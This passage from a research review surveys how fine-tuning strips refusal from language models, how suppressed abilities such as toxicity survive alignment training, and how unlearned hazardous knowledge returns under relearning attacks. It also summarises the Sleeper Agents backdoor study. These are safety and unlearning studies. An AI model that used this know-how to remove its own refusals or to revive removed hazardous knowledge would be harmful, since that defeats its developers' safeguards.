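To estimate where refusal breaks down, Lee, Lee and colleagues ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal vector with the original's for every token the model wrote. Replacing it at an early layer didn't restore refusal, because the later layers, which fine-tuning had also changed, still produced a compliant answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal returned rather suddenly when they made the replacement at about layer 15. The fine-tuned layers after that could still refuse if they received the right input, so much of the machinery for refusal was still in the weights, suppressed rather than erased.

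Freezing layers and repeating the training changed the result.

| Layers frozen in Llama 3.1 8B | Layer at which refusal returns |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

With layers 0 to 17 frozen, fine-tuning can't damage refusal at layer 15, but it can still prevent refusal by changing later layers. The estimate of layer 15 was correct for the first training run but didn't predict where the second would damage refusal. In the five other models, the damage moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen ones. The layers that could still change also changed more, on average 1.57 times as much per trained matrix in Llama. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that this happens when fewer layers are free to learn.

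A more extreme version of the experiment let only four layers change. When only the first four changed, the six models refused at most 32% of harmful requests, and Llama-Guard rated 50% to 95% of their answers unsafe. When only the last four changed, five of the models again lost most of their refusals, but the answers were often harmless. Llama-Guard rated at most 28% of answers unsafe for both OLMo 2 models, Qwen2.5-14B and Tulu 3 (a Llama model with different safety training). Training only the last layers may remove the words of a refusal without making the model produce the harmful content requested.

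This is an effect of depth, and it goes against the intuitive hypothesis that early layers protect whatever they contribute to safety. If they did, training them alone should have done less harm than training the last layers. Ordinary fine-tuning may still leave the early layers mostly unchanged. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that it damages the representations involved in refusal most in the middle to late layers. But the model is sensitive to changes in the early layers, because everything later depends on them.

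### Thin changes over intact abilities

Refusal may be easy to remove partly because safety training adds little to what the model already has. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.946 to 0.976 in models with safety training and 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models they were made from. A classifier that used only which words a prompt contained reached about 0.84, so much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is in their vocabulary. The models had already learned to represent this difference during pretraining, and safety training mostly adds the decision to refuse.

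#### A rule added to an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this kind of addition in small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, a model learned to count how often the letter a occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could therefore get every answer right by counting a and adding one. If f is the old ability, the new one is

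g(f(x)), where f(x) = number of a's and g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost the ability to count a. It also often failed on strings where the two counts didn't differ by one, as expected if it had learned the wrapper.

They looked for the wrapper by pruning the units whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, removing 5 to 15 units restored most of the ability to count a's, and performance on the new task fell. Probes could still read the number of a's from the internal vectors. The wrapper's components were often in the later half of the network.

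The experiment was designed so that a small change to the model would be enough to learn the new task. When the new data lacked the convenient relation between the two letters and the learning rate was ten times higher, fine-tuning also altered the model's attention to the old letter. Probes on the old ability also got worse in some settings at the higher rate. So training tends to produce a wrapper around an existing ability when that ability nearly solves the new task and the weights change slowly. Refusal probably meets the first condition, since the model can already recognise harmful requests.

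Jain and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary language modelling. They trained a model to write children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of its stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. Both models were then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small. Even so, the comparison with a control is better evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning than a count of training steps alone.

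#### An offset spread over many layers

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found intact abilities under a very different kind of change. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of continuations, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. If π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original, the loss is

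−log σ(z), where z = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

Here β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes z up with strength 1 − σ(z), which shrinks as the model favours the preferred text by a wider margin than it did before this training. The loss does not require the model to lose the ability to write the rejected text.

The team trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched the MLPs for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe. The tokens closest to these vectors were mostly insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's output lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

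DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic value vectors practically unchanged. In fact, it had hardly changed any weights. What fell was the activation of the toxic vectors. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset δ in the running vector, so a toxic vector's activation became

m = f((x + δ) · k)

which is lower than before because δ points away from the key k. Most of the offset came from value vectors whose own keys were inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive key gives a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. The value vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to δ, and the negative activations turned these shifts around. Each contribution was tiny, but thousands of them were enough.

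To check this account, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic vectors by ten, so that even a weak match activated them strongly. The toxicity score returned to 0.458 while perplexity on ordinary text stayed at about 23.3, which showed that the training had left the model's ability to write toxic text intact.

Jain and colleagues found a compact change, often in later layers, while Lee, Bai and colleagues found a diffuse one across many layers. The second team suggest, but haven't tested, that the training objective explains the difference, because preference training usually penalises moving far from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. The old ability remained in both studies, so spreading a new behaviour over many layers didn't guarantee that it replaced the old one. Both studies used small models, and the GPT-2 study reactivated toxicity by a deliberate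 edit, so it doesn't measure how long the offset would last under further fine-tuning.

### Planted behaviours and adversarial training

The 2021 study of BERT by Li and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on how depth affects planted behaviours. It found that behaviours planted in early layers survived better, though not on every dataset. BERT is also small by current standards, and the study used it to classify text rather than write it.

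Research on larger language models has mostly varied factors other than location. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to provoke by accident but did not remove it.

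Persistence in that study therefore varied with model size and the kind of training. The study didn't compare behaviours stored at different depths, so it can't show whether layer also mattered. The result on cues fits the other evidence on thin changes. Training on provoking inputs can only correct what those inputs bring out, and it may do so just by narrowing the conditions under which a behaviour appears. Adversarial training doesn't reliably make the removal of facts durable either, as Yan and colleagues found when retraining undid their more robust version of RMU.

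### Robustness that fades in early layers

Early layers can lose a useful property even when the task never changes. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how well image classifiers cope with noise, blur and other natural damage to photographs, as opposed to adversarial inputs. During training, they compared each layer's representations of clean and damaged versions of the same images. In the early layers, these representations were most alike near the start of training and then grew less alike. The last layers showed no such decline.

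The similarity alone is weak evidence, since a barely trained layer may be insensitive to damage only because it represents all images crudely. Interventions are more convincing. In one, Yang and colleagues stopped updating the early layers partway through training but kept training the later ones. In another, they restored an earlier version of the early layers and then trained them at a much lower learning rate. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on damaged ImageNet photographs.

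| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 |
| Early layers frozen partway | 42.5 |
| Early layers restored, then trained slowly | 43.1 |

The gains are modest, but either intervention lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 84.6% to 84.2% in a smaller network trained on 100 classes. Ordinary training had evidently been changing the early layers in ways that slightly improved accuracy on clean images but reduced it more on damaged ones.

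Freezing worked here, whereas it mostly failed to preserve refusal. It probably worked because the later layers were still learning to classify the same images, so training did not reward them for undoing the early layers' robustness. In the refusal experiments, the new data rewarded compliance, so training pushed any unfrozen layers to work around the frozen ones.

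## What else predicts whether removed content comes back

Training can work around frozen layers, so researchers have also looked for predictors of durability that don't depend on depth. Some concern the model before unlearning, such as how much the unwanted content has in common with everything else. Others concern how unlearning changes the weights, or the data used in later training.

### Entanglement with the content to keep

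Entanglement is the degree to which content to remove and content to keep share representations or weights. It is a plausible reason why unlearning damages other abilities, but most studies of it had varied the data or the unlearning method while keeping the model fixed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model. They trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects. They applied the masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, then kept the reserved weights instead of deleting them.

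To check the separation, they averaged each text's final-layer vectors and compared the averages for biology texts with those for other subjects. On three measures, more masking meant more separation, with the largest jump between 40% and 60% masking.

The team then used WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularisation (WDR) to unlearn biology in every model. None of these methods used information about the masking. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under WGA and RMU, retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. Under WDR, the rise was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The model with 20% masking was also an exception to the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

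These figures measure collateral damage. The team did not retrain the models, so a model that lost its biology knowledge and little else might still regain it within a few training steps.

Masking also changed more than entanglement, a possibility Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It pushed biology into the reserved weights, so the more separated models also stored it in a more definite place. Those models probably knew less biology to begin with, as Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model did, so a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in them as in the other models.

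### Longer training before unlearning

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises well only after a long period without progress. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to image networks saved before and after grokking. They tried to remove between 15% and 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes. One method, SCRUB, trains a network to move its outputs away from those of the original network on the images to be forgotten and to match them on the images to be retained. In a small convolutional network, SCRUB lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to 25.1% when applied before grokking and to 3.7% when applied after it.

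The lower figure isn't clearly better. The other images of both classes stayed in the retain set, so a network retrained without the forgotten images would still recognise many of them. Accuracy of 3.7% suggests that the network learned to avoid the right label, which is a form of suppression.

The comparison of retained abilities has a similar problem. After SCRUB, the late ResNet checkpoints scored 8 to 9 points higher on test images than the early ones, but they had already scored higher before any unlearning (80.7% versus 73.7%).

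Liang and Li also found that the gradients for the forget and retain sets were less aligned after grokking. This fits the entanglement explanation, since less aligned gradients should interfere less. The extra training took five to six times as long, and they present it as a way to study representations rather than as a recommendation. Their main comparisons measure forgetting and damage, not whether the forgotten images would be harder to bring back.

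### How unrelated training revives content

Forgotten content can come back even when nobody trains on any of it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. Their forget set was 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual ones because a network recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it has trained on those particular pictures.

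The network retrained without the 500 pictures got just under half of them right. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level. The team then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set alone. The retrained network's accuracy on the 500 pictures hardly changed, while networks unlearned with SCRUB and some other methods returned to nearly 100%. The effect was slightly weaker when they fine-tuned on new test images instead of the retain set.

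A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the original weights θ⁰ nearly minimise the loss on the retain set, so that close to them the loss is roughly

L_retain ≈ constant + ½ Σ λ_k d_k²

where d_k is the distance from θ⁰ along direction k and λ_k measures how steeply the retain loss rises that way. Unlearning moves the weights away from θ⁰. Training on the retain set then shrinks each d_k, and after time t it has undone a share

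1 − e^(−λ_k t)

of the movement. If λ_k t is 3, training has reversed 95% of the unlearning step along that direction. Where the retain loss is a hundred times flatter, it has reversed only 3%. The retain set contains no forgotten pictures, but it draws the weights back towards values that were fitted to all the pictures.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* provides a direct check, because it uses two-layer networks in which researchers can read each logical clause from the weights. They erased one clause in three ways: gradient ascent, a task-vector method and distillation. The task-vector method calculated how further training on the clause would change the weights, then subtracted that change. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. The table gives the median number of fine-tuning epochs, up to a limit of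 60, before the network again recognised the clause in 80% of cases.

| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

The distilled networks are a control, showing that a network doesn't learn the erased clause from the other clauses. Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause.

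*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* also measured how much of the weights' movement during recovery ran along the line of the erasing step. After task-vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, the average share was between 0.96 and 1. A random movement would give about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. The paper doesn't establish why unrelated clauses push the weights back, but its results match the calculation well.

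The distilled networks also failed to relearn the clause within 60 epochs when the training data included it. The researchers suggest that a network with a new encoding for the other clauses has little room for another one. Recovery time can therefore depend on how easily a network learns as well as on what it still retains.

### Distance from the original weights

The calculation holds only near θ⁰. If unlearning moves the weights far enough, training on the retain set may lead to a different solution, one that never fitted the forgotten pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the weights before and after unlearning:

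distance = √Σ(θ_i^unlearned − θ_i⁰)²

Methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted retraining better. SCRUB moved them little and failed, while methods that also penalised large weights moved them more and did better.

They also tested blends of the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. Accuracy collapsed midway between the original network and the retrained one, which means that the two are separate solutions. It did not collapse between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB. The team designed a method to produce this collapse on purpose, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted retraining less than methods designed to move them far. They therefore consider distance from the original weights the better predictor.

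Two simple methods worked best. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The other is WDR, which Wybitul and colleagues later used in their entanglement experiment. Both resemble partial retraining, since they disturb the whole network and rebuild it from data that excludes the forgotten pictures. Distance may predict durability because it reflects how much of the old network is gone. The most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy.

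In extreme cases, retraining can fail to restore removed content because unlearning has broken the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies outcomes by whether unlearning ruined abilities the model was meant to keep and whether retraining restored the forgotten ones. Language models that had received many unlearning requests at a high learning rate sometimes lost both kinds of ability permanently. The researchers rarely saw permanent loss limited to the forget set, which is what a developer would want, and they describe their one example as only seemingly irreversible.

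Siddiqui and colleagues left for future work the question of which layers matter most. Their distance measure adds up changes across the whole network, so the same total could come from one layer or from many.

### Which weights change

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that a change lasts if it falls on weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. They measure this with the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG. For a weight W_ij that connects input j to result i, let x_j^f be the typical size of input j on texts from the forget set and x_j^r its typical size on texts from the retain set. The weight's importance to each set is

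F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / (x_j^r + ε)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / (x_j^f + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Let D_ij be the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight. The score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers, taken over all the attention and MLP matrices in the network's layers. Multiplying every change by ten leaves FRAG the same, so the score is independent of distance. Calculating it takes less than half a minute on a 1-billion-weight model and requires no retraining.

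The reasoning behind FRAG comes from the update rule for a single layer. If input j is inactive on the retain set, training on that set can't change W_ij, so an edit to that weight persists. This is a claim about location in the sense of exact weights, but F identifies weights used more on the forget set than on the retain set, regardless of their depth or where the content was originally stored.

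Even in theory, the protection is incomplete. Inputs are rarely exactly zero, and even tiny gradients can matter with Adam. Other weights might learn to compensate for the edit. Training on the forget set would activate the input again, so Chen and colleagues also tested this stronger attack.

They used the same benchmark as Lee and colleagues, a set of questions about invented authors. They made models unlearn some of the authors, then retrained them for one epoch on the forget and retain sets together. The table gives their averages for a 1-billion-weight Llama model. Extraction strength is the measure that Lee and colleagues used, and utility combines nine measures of retained ability. Selective pruning deletes MLP units, while the team's own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), deletes individual weights with high F.

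| Method | Extraction strength after unlearning | After retraining | Utility after unlearning | Distance | FRAG (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.7 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
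| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 | 0.393 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 111.5 | 3.159 |
| FRP, sparing more retain weights | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 81.4 | 3.020 |

In the first row, one epoch taught a model very little about authors it had never seen, so most of the increase in the other rows is old content coming back. FRP resisted retraining better than selective pruning, although it moved the weights less far.

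Across 30 unlearned models with 1 or 3 billion weights, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of content that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that FRAG ranked the models perfectly. FRP follows the same principle as FRAG, so the team also calculated the correlations without the FRP models. They were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The score is much less useful for choosing between ordinary training methods. In the table, gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU all score close to zero, and among these four, more content returns when the score is higher. RMU has the highest score and by far the largest return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely. The overall correlation must be due in good part to the gap between pruning and all the other methods, and perhaps also to differences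 in forget set size.

An experiment with random noise shows more clearly why distance can mislead. The team added noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which moved the weights about as far as FRP did. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous computer-security knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. Retraining didn't raise that accuracy, so the noisy model looked robust when judged by distance or by the size of the recovery. Its FRAG (× 100) was 0.39, compared with 9.20 for FRP.

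FRP itself is costly. It lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and accuracy on the hazardous questions was still 42.9%.

### Directions that retraining can reverse

Even within the same layers, how much of a change retraining reverses also depends on the direction of the change. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the directions in which the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary across texts from the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed activations along the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

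Their theory gives the share that retraining reverses along direction k as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. The formula has the same shape as the earlier one, with variance in place of the steepness of the retain loss. Facts in the forget set share the dominant directions, so retraining on some facts affects the others too. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary forgetting works in much the same way.

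Xiao and colleagues then removed the dominant directions from the vectors before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined this with two losses, RMU and MLP breaking (which makes each MLP's output perpendicular to its original output), and with an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients. To test this, they made the model unlearn questions on hazardous computer-security knowledge, retrained it on 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. The original model scored 57.6%.

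| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU, minor directions in the loss | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU, filtered gradients | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU, both | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking, minor directions in the loss | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP breaking, filtered gradients | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking, both | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Changing the loss alone helped very little. The researchers note that a loss defined on minor directions doesn't keep the resulting weight changes within them, which may be why the method also needs filtered gradients. When both changes were applied to MLP breaking, accuracy after retraining was only 5.7 points higher than before, and the model kept almost all of its general ability. The choice of loss also mattered, since RMU with the same two changes ended almost 12 points higher.

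McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, choose a direction for a different reason, to spare the retain set. Their update is

Δθ = η G⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where L_forget rises as the forgotten text becomes less likely, and G measures how strongly the outputs on the retain set respond to each change in the weights. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shrinks the update along directions that would disturb those outputs and enlarges it along the others. By the calculation above, such an update should survive training on the retain set fairly well. But fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened it, perhaps because other data respond to different directions. A developer who has kept the update can often apply it again after fine-tuning. This wouldn't stop someone who has a copy of the weights and doesn't want the content removed.

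The optimiser affects the direction too. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual unlearning losses but replaces Adam with optimisers that treat each weight matrix as a whole. It reports that less content returned when the model was retrained.

### Similar wording brings answers back

How much content returns also depends on the later data. Xu and colleagues matched the amount of retraining data to the size of the forget set and found that models recovered fastest on the forget set itself, and more slowly on retained or unrelated text. A common explanation for recovery on other text is that it concerns a related topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording matters more. They measure the similarity of two sentences as

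similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The researchers made a 7-billion-weight Llama model forget ten of the invented authors, fine-tuned it on one of two datasets, and then tested it. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The first dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first dataset and 0.45 for the second.

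The second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods tested, even though only the first dataset contains those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first dataset restored none of them, while the second restored some within a few steps. This is further evidence that models can store a fact separately in each direction, as Meng and colleagues noted about the Space Needle.

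To find out why, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into the standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the phrasing than on the name. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing, which was the same for every name, and training on other authors restored it. The phrasing played much the same role as the shared readout weight in the four-fact model, which suggests that this predictor, too, depends partly on which function unlearning changed.

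To test a remedy, the team had another model paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning, which lowered the questions' similarity to the second dataset from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps on the paraphrases, no names returned. Unlearning also needed fewer steps, so it did less damage to what the model knew about the other authors.

Their evidence from an existing benchmark, BLUR, is weaker. BLUR had concluded that training on a closely related topic revives the most content, but its datasets differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and reported the best score reached during training, placeholder Latin text revived knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. They attribute this to similar wording, but the similarity scores, 0.18 and 0.19, are both low and may be typical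 of any two texts. The cause might instead be that almost any training pulls a shallowly unlearned model partway back towards its old weights.

### Content the model never learned

The most durable way to keep content out of a model is never to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale than the filtering comparison for selective gradient masking. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a looser version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the list would have removed. Neither filter noticeably lowered the models' general abilities.

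The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps, on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, changes a model's internal vectors for harmful texts so that they no longer resemble the originals. Its effect quickly wore off even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the removed subject stayed the same. The retrained image network in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment behaved the same way, because neither it nor the filtered models contained old content that unrelated training could restore.

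It was hard to measure what a model didn't know, because it could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, expecting it to make the correct facts harder to learn. It gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

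Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

The developer also has to know before pretraining what to leave out. Someone who discovers Marta Lindqvist's number in a finished model could remove the directory from the data, but would then have to retrain the model from scratch.
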